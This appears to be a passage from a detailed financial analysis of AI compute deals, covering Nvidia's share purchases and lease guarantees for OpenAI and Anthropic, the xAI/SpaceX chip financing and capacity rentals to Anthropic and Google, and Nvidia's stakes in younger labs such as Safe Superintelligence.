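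The staged payments would also have given OpenAI a reason to choose Nvidia again for each new gigawatt, even if a competitor's chips were somewhat cheaper. If OpenAI had run out of other investors, it might have accepted more expensive chips to get Nvidia's money, but it would have gained nothing from the offer if it could have sold the same shares to someone else for $10 billion.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave two explanations for the change. On February 1, 2026, he told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion had never been a commitment. In March, he said that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, so Nvidia would probably not get the chance to invest the full amount. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said only that the company hoped to remain a very large customer. Reuters reported in February that OpenAI was dissatisfied with the speed of some Nvidia chips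 for inference and had been looking for alternatives. The planned listing is a plausible reason to drop payments spread over many years, since a listed company can raise money from public investors, but it doesn't explain why the first payment tripled.

Nvidia doesn't seem to have paid the whole $30 billion to OpenAI at once. In its filing for the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia (2026) reported net additions of $31.0 billion to its holdings in private companies over six months, including $17.9 billion in the first three months. The $30 billion for OpenAI and the $10 billion pledged to Anthropic add up to more than that, so some of the $40 billion was still outstanding in July unless Nvidia paid much of the Anthropic money before late January. It had then committed $25 billion to further equity investments, subject to conditions, and expected to pay $18 billion of it by the end of January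 2027.

### The guarantee in Ohio

In August 2026 Nvidia again linked its financial support for OpenAI to its chips, this time through a guarantee. OpenAI wanted to lease a campus in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary. The full 10-gigawatt project would cost more than $500 billion including the chips, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating (one that indicates a low risk of default), so the lenders wanted to rely on Nvidia's.

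Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of certain lease and power payments if OpenAI's affiliate defaults. The guarantee covers about 4.25 gigawatts of IT load, the power that reaches the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads. It takes effect in stages as SB Energy completes nine phases of construction, with the first expected in 2028. Nvidia's exposure then shrinks as OpenAI pays rent over the 20-year leases, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

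In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. This ties OpenAI to Nvidia more firmly than the letter of intent would have, because OpenAI could have abandoned the letter after any gigawatt. Twenty years is also long enough to replace the chips several times.

Nvidia's shares fell 5% in July after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was in talks to guarantee $250 billion. By mid-August, the guarantee had shrunk to less than $120 billion. The newspaper attributed the cut to investors' concerns about Nvidia's exposure, but most of it came from covering only about half of the campus, which alone would lower $250 billion to $125 billion. Nvidia also kept an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts, so it could still take on much of the risk later.

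Nvidia may never pay anything under the guarantee. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) confirmed that it had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by that date, which is unsurprising because most of the leases haven't started. If there were a 10% chance that Nvidia would have to pay the full $105 billion, the expected cost would be $10.5 billion, which is modest compared with the value of the chips it hopes to sell for the site. But OpenAI would be most likely to default during a slump in AI, when Nvidia's own sales would also be falling.

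| Arrangement with OpenAI | Amount | Link to Nvidia's chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Up to $100 billion | About $10 billion per gigawatt deployed | Gave way to the share purchase |
| Share purchase | $30 billion | No known requirement to buy chips | Agreed in early 2026, probably paid in stages |
| Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion | Site hosts only Nvidia systems, with limited exceptions | Signed; first phase expected in 2028 |
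| Support for the rest of the Ohio site | Not yet set | Further Nvidia capacity at the same site | Nvidia can decide later |
| Financing for OpenAI's chip purchases | Possibly $350 billion | Pays for the chips themselves | Under discussion in August |

Nvidia would help arrange the $350 billion in the last row, most of which would presumably come from outside lenders. It has also signed preliminary agreements with several large investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. For some projects it may offer residual-value support, which means compensating lenders if used chips are worth less than expected.

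### The agreement with Anthropic and Microsoft

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a deal in which Nvidia pledged to invest up to $10 billion in the company and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud, running on Nvidia's systems, and to contract for up to one gigawatt of additional capacity. According to Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025), the deal made Claude the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

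Nvidia's money returns to it less directly in the Anthropic deal than in the OpenAI deal. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing time, and Microsoft buys the chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's and Microsoft's investments add up to half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment. Microsoft supplies a third of the investment but receives all the cloud revenue. Nvidia supplies the other two-thirds and earns its return through Microsoft's chip orders, so it relies on Microsoft to buy new chips for Anthropic instead of using machines Microsoft already owns.

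Anthropic and Nvidia also agreed to work together on design and engineering for the first time. They planned to make Claude run better on Nvidia's chips and to adapt future chips to Claude's needs. The collaboration could be worth more to Nvidia than its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic had built much of its capacity on Google's and Amazon's chips, and every improvement to the software for Nvidia's chips makes it easier for Anthropic to rent them from a cloud provider when it next needs capacity.

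Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft has since grown to $44.9 billion, and Nvidia was one of the seven chip and cloud companies that bought non-voting shares in Anthropic's November 2026 listing. If Nvidia made its first investment at the same $350 billion valuation as Google, the full $10 billion would have bought just under 3% of Anthropic.

### What a gigawatt is worth to Nvidia

The letter of intent set Nvidia's investment at $10 billion per gigawatt. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that each generation of Nvidia systems at the Ohio site could mean roughly 1.5 million GPUs and $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue (quoted in Peddie, *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*). Dividing that revenue by 4.25 gigawatts gives $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The figure would be somewhat lower if the letter's gigawatts included power for cooling, so $40 billion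 is a reasonable round number.

At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, those chips would cost about $10 billion to make and leave a gross profit of $30 billion. If Nvidia invested $10 billion in the lab as part of the deal, it would have $20 billion left in cash and $10 billion of shares. The investment would cover a quarter of the lab's chip bill.

That can look like a 25% discount, but Nvidia gets shares for its money. Call the investment I, the price of the chips P, and the eventual value of each dollar of shares v. The effective discount is then

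I × (1 − v) ÷ P.

The discount is the full 25% if the shares become worthless (v = 0) and zero if they hold their value.

| Eventual value of shares bought for $10 billion | Effective discount on $40 billion of chips | Gross margin after the discount |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25% | 67% |
| $5 billion | 12.5% | 71% |
| $10 billion | None | 75% |
| $20 billion | Nvidia earns 25% more than the list price | 80% |

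Even in the worst case, Nvidia would make two dollars of gross profit for every dollar it spent making the chips. That profit may be shrinking, since secwatch.observer lists a forecast gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter ending in January 2027. At 71.5%, the same chips would cost $11.4 billion to make, and the worst-case margin would be 62%.

Whether Nvidia's investment gives a lab a discount on chips depends on what other investors would pay for the same shares. If another investor would have paid only $8 billion for shares that Nvidia bought for $10 billion, the extra $2 billion would amount to a 5% discount on $40 billion of chips. In OpenAI's 2026 round, Amazon and SoftBank bought shares at the same valuation as Nvidia, so there was probably little or no discount. But OpenAI got money early, which can be nearly as useful as a discount. If a lab rented $40 billion of chips over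 five years at $8 billion a year, ignoring interest and the cost of the building, a $10 billion investment would cover the first 15 months of rent, by which time the chips should be earning revenue.

Buying shares in OpenAI lets Nvidia help one customer without changing the price for everyone else. If Nvidia had given OpenAI a discount instead, its other large customers would soon have heard about it and asked for the same. A 10% price cut for every data-centre customer would have cost Nvidia $10.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October, more than its planned investment for one gigawatt.

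Unlike a price cut, shares also let Nvidia profit if the lab does well. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of net gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its financial year, equal to 17% of its profit before tax. Most of the gains were on shares it still held. Such gains can shrink quickly, though. In the next quarter they were only $1.8 billion, net of a $1 billion loss on private companies, according to Osmonbekov.

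Buying shares in a customer also makes Nvidia's accounts look better than giving it a discount would. A $10 billion discount would lower Nvidia's reported revenue and gross margin, while a $10 billion share purchase at a fair price changes neither and appears on the balance sheet as an asset. An analyst who looks only at revenue could therefore miss how much Nvidia spent to support its sales.

AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, offered OpenAI something much closer to a price cut. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each, and it gets no OpenAI shares in return. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. If AMD's shares were worth $200 each, the full grant would be worth $32 billion, or about $5.3 billion per gigawatt. AMD had to win a customer that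 already used Nvidia, which may explain why it offered more.

### Does Nvidia finance its own sales?

Critics call these arrangements circular financing, because Nvidia's money can return to it as revenue. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that a cynic could accuse the company of "just generating their own demand". Peddie writes that Nvidia is turning from a technology company into a finance company.

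Many critics compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers of the late 1990s. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed in 1998 to lend the young phone company Winstar up to $2 billion, much of it to buy Lucent's own equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. Lucent and its competitors had made many such loans, and part of the demand they reported in the boom years existed only because of this lending. When the borrowers failed, the lenders lost both the money and the customers.

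Nvidia answers that its investments are small compared with its sales, and that it doesn't require the companies it invests in to buy its products. The first claim was accurate when it began making this argument in 2025, but a year later it was much weaker:

| First nine months of Nvidia's financial year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $147.8 billion | $293.6 billion |
| Shares bought in other companies | $4.95 billion | $58.1 billion |
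| Share purchases as a percentage of revenue | 3.3% | 19.8% |

Only part of the money Nvidia spent on these purchases could have come back as chip orders, because it also bought shares in companies that don't buy many GPUs. Its pledges to OpenAI and Anthropic total $40 billion, or 14% of the nine months' revenue. The amount that came back as sales was smaller, since Nvidia had probably not paid the full $40 billion and both labs spend on many other things. On these figures, at least 86% of Nvidia's revenue in that period did not come from money it invested in the two labs.

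Nvidia probably also had other buyers for most of the chips OpenAI ordered. It told investors in August that it was short of supply, and in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) it described its chips as fully used in every cloud it serves. Nvidia has an interest in saying that demand is strong, but Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in one quarter is good evidence that people are paying to use the chips. In the telecom boom, by contrast, companies laid far more fibre than anyone was using.

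The claim that Nvidia doesn't require purchases seems true of the $30 billion share purchase. It was not true of the letter of intent, under which OpenAI would get money only as it installed Nvidia's systems, and it isn't true of the Ohio guarantee. Anthropic's spending commitment is legally to Microsoft, but the companies announced it together with the investment and said Nvidia's chips would provide the capacity. Nvidia can therefore use this defense much more easily for its shareholdings than for its guarantees.

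Nvidia's July filing gives its critics some support. In it, Nvidia warns that many AI clouds and labs "currently lack the ability" to obtain long-term contracts and investment-grade financing, which could slow its revenue growth, and it presents its guarantees as part of the solution. So Nvidia itself expects its financing to increase its sales. The soundness of those sales depends on whether the labs can pay the rent once the buildings open.

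Nvidia has a similar arrangement with some of the AI clouds. In the spring and summer of 2026, it began promising to rent computing capacity they failed to sell to others, typically for six years. A cloud company can then buy Nvidia's chips knowing it will have at least one customer. Nvidia pays nothing if demand is strong, and may get a share of the cloud's revenue, but if demand is weak it has to rent back chips it sold. These promises totaled $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October.

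Nvidia's customers are also taking longer to pay. They owed it $63.1 billion in July, up 55% in three months, while revenue grew by only 18%. Tunguz, an investor, calculated that the average time to payment rose to 60 days from 45, after eight quarters at 43 to 46 days, and sees this as a sign that Nvidia will have to lend more to weaker customers. Kress attributed the change to longer payment terms for certain customers with investment-grade ratings, who can have between 90 days and a year to pay. OpenAI has no such rating, so the delay is weak evidence of whether labs can pay their bills.

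The figures suggest that circular financing had only a small effect on Nvidia's revenue up to October 2026. The bigger risk is to future sales. In Ohio alone, $150 billion to $200 billion of chip revenue depends on a customer that needed Nvidia's credit to sign the lease. Nvidia is much stronger than Lucent was and could probably survive a default there, since the $105 billion limit equals less than five months of profit at its October-quarter rate. But a slump that made OpenAI default would also greatly reduce Nvidia's profit and hurt the suppliers that had expanded to serve it.

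### One supplier, two competitors

Nvidia's stakes give it little reason to favour either lab over the other. Suppose it sent a scarce shipment of chips to Anthropic instead of OpenAI, which raised Anthropic's value by $5 billion and lowered OpenAI's by the same amount. With 3% of Anthropic and 3.5% of OpenAI, Nvidia would gain $150 million on one stake and lose $175 million on the other. Both amounts are tiny compared with the $30 billion of gross profit Nvidia makes on a gigawatt of chips. OpenAI's value would have to rise by about $860 billion, roughly doubling, for a 3.5% stake to gain as much.

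Nvidia therefore has a strong interest in labs buying more computing power and only a weak interest in which lab wins. Labs in which it has no stake have more reason to worry about supply, because in a shortage even a small stake could be enough reason for Nvidia to serve the labs it has invested in first, as the economic theory of rationing predicts. When Nvidia announced its plans with OpenAI, it told reporters that it would treat every customer as a top priority, whether or not it owned a stake.

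There isn't enough public evidence to check that promise. Tech Times names OpenAI as an early customer for Vera Rubin, but OpenAI's size alone could explain that. Nvidia estimates that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company" renting capacity from Nvidia's cloud customers. OpenAI uses that phrase to describe itself. Amazon designs its own AI chips, yet Peddie reports that it plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. That suggests Nvidia isn't withholding chips from competitors, though it doesn't show who gets them first. Neither Nvidia nor the cloud companies publish delivery dates.

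Nvidia's knowledge of both labs is a more immediate concern. Its engineers work with OpenAI and Anthropic on future systems, so they probably learn more about each lab's plans than they could from its chip orders. Nvidia has little reason to pass OpenAI's plans to Anthropic, since it would lose the trust of a huge customer. But it could use what it learned from both labs when designing its own products or deciding which start-ups to fund.

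The stakes may protect Nvidia from other chipmakers more than they change the competition between labs. In Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), Huang defended the investments by saying it was important for Nvidia's chips to run all the top models. According to Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp*, the aims of the OpenAI and Anthropic investments include closer technical relationships, good financial returns, and wider use of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If the investments led the labs to turn down better chips from AMD or Google, customers would eventually pay more for AI.

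So far neither lab has stopped buying from Nvidia's competitors. Within six weeks of the letter of intent, OpenAI had announced large plans with two of them:

| OpenAI's chip supplier | Announced plan | Financial link |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts | Nvidia buys OpenAI shares and guarantees leases |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | OpenAI can earn AMD shares |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips designed with OpenAI, by the end of 2029 | None announced with the plan |
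| Amazon | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium chips | Amazon invests in OpenAI |

Nvidia's share of these 28 gigawatts is about 36%, and OpenAI's reported plan to buy TPUs would reduce it further. OpenAI may never build all of this planned capacity. It has also given Nvidia near-exclusive use of the Ohio site, which is large enough to change the final shares considerably. Still, OpenAI took Nvidia's $30 billion after announcing the AMD and Broadcom deals, so Nvidia evidently did not insist that OpenAI drop them.

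Anthropic depends on Nvidia even less. Most of the capacity in its 2025 agreement with Microsoft should run on Nvidia's chips, but its minimum commitment to Microsoft is about 5% of everything it has committed to buy. It has committed far more money to TPUs, and it ordered several more gigawatts of them five months after accepting Nvidia's pledge.

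## xAI and SpaceX: from chip buyer to seller of computing power

Anthropic uses more of Nvidia's chips than its contract with Microsoft suggests, because it also rents them from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX entered this business by absorbing xAI, the lab Musk founded in 2023, which makes the Grok models. Nvidia helped finance xAI's chips in 2025. Less than a year later, SpaceX was renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of Grok's main competitors.

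### How investors paid for xAI's chips

In autumn 2025 xAI was building Colossus 2, its second large data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The company wanted to own most of its data centres instead of relying on cloud providers, but could not pay for them alone, according to *Musk’s xAI pursuing $20 billion Nvidia chips lease deal* (2025). xAI turned to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that had long backed Musk's companies. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

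In October, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) reported that the financing had grown to $20 billion and would go partly through a special-purpose vehicle. The plan had four steps:

1. Investors would provide about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. Valor led the equity raise, and Verdict, a business news site, named the investment firms Apollo and Diameter among the other participants. Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion.
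2. The vehicle would buy Nvidia GPUs for Colossus 2.
3. xAI would rent the GPUs for five years, with a route to owning them later.
4. The vehicle would use the rent to repay its lenders with interest, and the equity investors would keep what was left.

Nvidia would therefore have supplied at most a tenth of the money, compared with about a quarter of the cost of the chips under its letter of intent with OpenAI. It is unclear whether Nvidia's money was for the vehicle or for xAI itself, though Converge Digest, citing Bloomberg, reported that Nvidia would get a stake in xAI. The difference matters because an investor in the vehicle would be paid from rent, while the value of a stake in xAI would depend on Grok's success.

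The chips, not xAI's other assets, secured the loans. If xAI stopped paying when the vehicle still owed $8 billion, and the used chips sold for $6 billion, the lenders would lose $2 billion and the equity investors would get nothing more. Nvidia could lose its investment but would keep the money it had received for the chips. xAI could no longer use the chips to train and run Grok.

Valor carried out one part of the plan through a vehicle that bought $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 chips, and leased it to an xAI subsidiary. The lease was triple-net, meaning the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance on top of the rent. Apollo's funds led $3.5 billion of the financing (de la Maza, *Apollo funds back $3.5B GPU lease to power xAI compute and scale*).

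The final terms protected investors better than the early reports suggested. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three leases with Valor that total $20.2 billion in payments, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees all three. If xAI stops paying, Valor can claim the rent from the guarantor, so its investors lose money only if the guarantor also fails to pay. A guarantee from a subsidiary with few other assets would be much weaker than one from SpaceX itself.

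Wallstreetcn's *Musk's "Financial Skills"* (2025) pointed out that the whole structure depended on xAI earning enough to pay the rent. That was a reasonable worry, because in 2025 xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. In the first four months of 2026, its payments to Valor averaged about $480 million a month. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX more than twice that amount.

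### Who owns SpaceX after the merger

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, paying with its own shares. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, so xAI's shareholders received about a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June, offering 555.6 million shares at $135 each to raise $75 billion.

Any xAI shares that Nvidia held became SpaceX shares in the merger. If Nvidia had invested the full $2 billion in xAI at the merger valuation, it would have got about 0.16% of the combined company. It probably paid a lower price in 2025 and so got somewhat more. But SpaceX matters to Nvidia mainly as a customer. Musk aims to have more than a million GPUs running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Reuters.

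Google has owned part of SpaceX for much longer. In 2015 Google and the fund manager Fidelity together invested $1 billion for just under 10% of the company, and most of the money came from Google. Google's current stake is less clear. A company going public in the US has to list every holder of more than 5% of any class of voting shares, and Google is not on SpaceX's list. If the list is complete, Google owned fewer than 347 million shares before the offering, or less than 2.8% of SpaceX. Those shares would have been worth at most $47 billion at the offer price. That is a smaller stake than expected from the 2015 purchase, even allowing for the new shares issued since, so Google may have sold some shares or hold some that the list does not count.

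Google's Class A shares in SpaceX would carry votes, unlike its shares in Anthropic, but those votes would have little effect because Musk holds more than 82% of the voting power and can choose the whole board. The directors include Donald Harrison, a senior Google executive, who can stay only as long as Musk supports him. Even so, a director learns far more about a company than an ordinary shareholder does. The US ban on competitors sharing directors could apply, since Grok competes with Gemini. That would depend on whether Harrison counts as an officer or representative of Google and on how large the competing sales are.

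Harrison's position is also awkward because Google would have an interest in any board discussion of ending SpaceX's contract with Anthropic, SpaceX's largest computing customer. Google is a shareholder in Anthropic, a rival supplier that might win the business, and the maker of a competing model.

### Renting capacity to competitors

In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. It also rented part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was moving its own training work. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX described the deal in its prospectus as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity".

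Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a discount in May and June, in a passage of the prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Either side could end the contracts on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that the terms had changed considerably by October:

| | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
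|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the contracts run to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Either side can first give notice | After three months, around August 2026 | January 2027 for one contract, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest end if either side gives notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |

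Anthropic expected to have all the capacity in December. It would then pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, more than five times the monthly average of its minimum commitment to Microsoft.

Google signed its own contract with SpaceX on June 5. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in total, for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment (Reuters, *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO*, 2026). If SpaceX misses a September 30 deadline and a one-month grace period, Google can leave or take fewer chips for a lower fee. After December 31, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

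Google agreed to pay about $8,400 a month per GPU, more than twice the $3,800 that Anthropic's original terms imply. Newer chips may explain much of the gap, since Colossus 1 contains some older ones. Cape Fear Advisors also inferred from the delivery deadline that SpaceX still had to install Google's chips when it signed the contract. Although Google designs its own AI chips, it said it needed the capacity as a short-term bridge because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, was even higher than it had expected.

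These contracts changed SpaceX's business within months. Its AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.6 billion in the third, overtaking revenue from its Starlink satellite internet service (Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for about $5.0 billion of SpaceX's revenue that quarter. If SpaceX booked all of that as AI revenue, about two-thirds of its AI revenue that quarter came from a competitor.

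The next table shows how the money moves. Chips, capacity or shares go in the opposite direction.

| Who pays | Who receives the money | What the payer gets | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Valor, Apollo and other investors | Valor's vehicle, and possibly xAI directly | Shares, or loans secured on the chips | Planned total of $20 billion, including up to $2 billion from Nvidia |
| Valor's vehicle | Nvidia and other equipment makers | GPUs and related equipment | $5.4 billion in one purchase |
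| SpaceX | Valor's vehicle | Use of the GPUs | $20.2 billion over three leases |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Capacity in Colossus 1 and 2 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Google | SpaceX | Capacity on about 110,000 GPUs | $920 million a month |
| Google | SpaceX | Shares | Most of a joint $1 billion investment in 2015 |

### Resale makes it harder to shut out rivals

Nvidia could use its chips to favour one lab only if that lab kept them for its own use. xAI rented a large part of its computing power to competitors. Neither Nvidia nor Valor stopped it from renting out capacity in Colossus 2, the site for which they had financed chips. Some of those chips may now run Claude, but the companies have not disclosed which machines each tenant uses.

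This is evidence against the fear that a supplier's investments will keep chips within the labs it funds. It also fits Nvidia's interest in selling more chips, whichever lab uses them, because a lab that can rent out spare capacity can afford to order more.

But SpaceX rented out capacity that Grok didn't need. ZURB, a weaker source, reports that xAI had struggled to run Colossus 1 well because of delays and chip bottlenecks. A lab with more demand than it could serve would have had less reason to rent out computing power, and such a lab is also the most likely to benefit if its rivals run short. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a supplier backs a lab that falls behind than when it backs the leader.

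Buying capacity from a competitor also costs more. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and said it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. It named this as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter (Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*). Anthropic did not name the supplier, but the sum matches what SpaceX earned from its largest customer. A lab that buys computing power from a rival can get the supply it needs and still have higher costs than a lab that owns its chips.

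### What a 90-day notice period means for the tenant

In June, SpaceX had to explain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, why it had not publicly filed its Anthropic contracts. It replied that its business did not depend on them. If they ended, it said, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. SpaceX had a legal reason to play down the contracts, but the claim was plausible because computing power was scarce. This is a problem for Anthropic because SpaceX owns all of Grok and would keep the whole benefit of weakening Claude. SpaceX would also lose very little rent if it could quickly find another customer.

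If SpaceX ended both contracts and needed two months to find tenants at the same price, it would lose about $6.2 billion in rent. That is a large loss for a company with third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, so SpaceX would be unlikely to end the contracts merely to harm a competitor. It might end them if a new version of Grok became popular and needed the chips. SpaceX has also agreed to pay $60 billion for Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (SiliconANGLE (2026)), which competes with Anthropic's coding products and also needs computing power. Anthropic would lose the capacity whether or not SpaceX meant to harm it.

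Anthropic would have trouble replacing SpaceX's computing capacity in 90 days. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that Anthropic would pay about $45.8 billion under its firm long-term commitments in the year to September 2027, or $3.8 billion a month. The SpaceX capacity costs nearly as much, at $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic gets less capacity per dollar. New data centres take a year or more to build, so Anthropic would have to outbid other tenants for existing machines or limit how much customers could use Claude.

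SpaceX could also raise the price by threatening to give notice. If market rents rose by 20%, it could ask Anthropic for another $620 million a month. Anthropic would probably pay if it would otherwise have to turn away customers.

A minimum spending commitment divides these risks differently. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, almost the same as the $120.5 billion maximum value of its SpaceX contracts. But if Anthropic gives notice to SpaceX as early as it can, it will owe at most about $19 billion for the months from December 2026. Its commitment to Google runs until 2033 and has no such exit.

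| What happens in 2027 | Cancellable contract with SpaceX | Minimum commitment to Google |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for Claude falls sharply | Anthropic can leave within months | Anthropic still owes the minimum |
| Chips become cheaper | Anthropic can leave or ask for a lower price | Anthropic may be stuck with an expensive contract |
| Chips become scarcer | SpaceX can leave or ask for a higher price | Google gives up promised revenue if it fails to deliver |
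| The supplier wants the chips for its own model | SpaceX can take them back on 90 days' notice | Depends on the delivery guarantees in the contract |

The last row matters most for control of compute. A commitment to spend money doesn't guarantee delivery of chips, and Google's management has said that its own frontier work has first claim on TPUs. Still, a supplier with a seven-year contract has to break it to take the capacity back, or at least forgo payment for it, whereas SpaceX can take its capacity back by giving written notice.

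Google depends less than Anthropic on the computing power it rents from SpaceX. Its payments of $920 million a month equal about 9% of Google Cloud's third-quarter revenue, and it can move work to its own TPUs as they become available. Its SpaceX shares offer little extra protection, because if SpaceX stopped renting to Google to help Grok, Google would recover less than 3% of any gain to SpaceX.

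SpaceX takes a risk too, because its chip leases from Valor last years and its customers can leave in months. Its second-quarter agreements included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales, although the Anthropic and Google deals had a combined headline value of about $75 billion. The contracted figure is probably lower because accountants generally count only the period before a customer can leave. If Anthropic and Google both gave notice when computing power was in oversupply, SpaceX would still owe Valor rent and would struggle to find new customers.

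Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. That suggests SpaceX valued the option to take its chips back more than the security of a long lease. By October, when Anthropic's payments had become a third of its revenue, SpaceX had agreed not to give notice until 2027. Unequal notice periods would suit Anthropic better. It could keep its right to leave on 90 days' notice, while SpaceX would have to give a year's notice, which is closer to the time it takes to build replacement capacity. SpaceX would presumably want a higher rent in return.

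## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

xAI now has SpaceX's revenue to help pay for its chips. Three younger labs had little besides their founders' reputations when Nvidia and, in two cases, Google bought shares in them. All three plan to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, and two of them rent Nvidia chips through Google's cloud.

| | Safe Superintelligence | Thinking Machines Lab | Ineffable Intelligence |
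|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy | Mira Murati and five co-founders | David Silver |
| Money raised | More than $7 billion | About $2 billion in 2025, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia in 2026 | $1.1 billion |
| Valuation | $32 billion | $12 billion, with talks at $40 billion or more | $5.1 billion |
| Known stakes | Nvidia and Alphabet | Nvidia | Nvidia and Google |
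| Chips | Mainly Google TPUs in 2025, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin to follow | Nvidia GB300, with Vera Rubin from 2027 | Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Known cloud provider | Google | Google | Google |
| Released | No confirmed product | Tinker and the Inkling models | No known product |

### Safe Superintelligence and its two chip suppliers

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Gross and Levy in June 2024. They wanted to build a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without having to sell other products first. Two years later SSI had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

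Alphabet and Nvidia invested in SSI in the spring of 2025, around the time of a funding round that valued it at $32 billion. Reuters reported the investments in *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, citing one person, and could not find out the terms. The same week, Google's cloud business announced that it would sell SSI access to TPUs. Two people told Reuters that SSI was doing most of its research on TPUs instead of GPUs.

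SSI had no product, but it could still help Google find customers for TPUs. Google had originally kept the chips for its own use, and other labs would take them more seriously if a researcher of Sutskever's standing chose them. Google's shares in SSI would also pay off if SSI found a better way to build AI than the Gemini team. Nvidia had less to gain at first because SSI mostly used TPUs, but its investment gave it a connection to a lab that might one day need far more chips.

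On July 27, 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a "substantial investment" in SSI, along with access to Vera Rubin systems. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI expected the investment to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. Neither company disclosed the amount. Bloomberg put it at several billion dollars, and *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) put it at about $5 billion.

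A gigawatt of Nvidia's chips costs roughly $40 billion, or $8 billion a year over five years, so $5 billion would rent an eighth of a gigawatt for five years. That is about 44,000 GPUs, or roughly 800 for each of SSI's 50 or so employees.

SSI has no revenue, so it has to pay for all of those chips with investors' money. Globes expected Nvidia to get its investment back through SSI's purchases of GPUs. This financing is more circular than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because those companies can pay for some of their chips from sales. Nvidia's investment is also tiny next to its revenue, so it affects SSI's choice of chips more than Nvidia's accounts.

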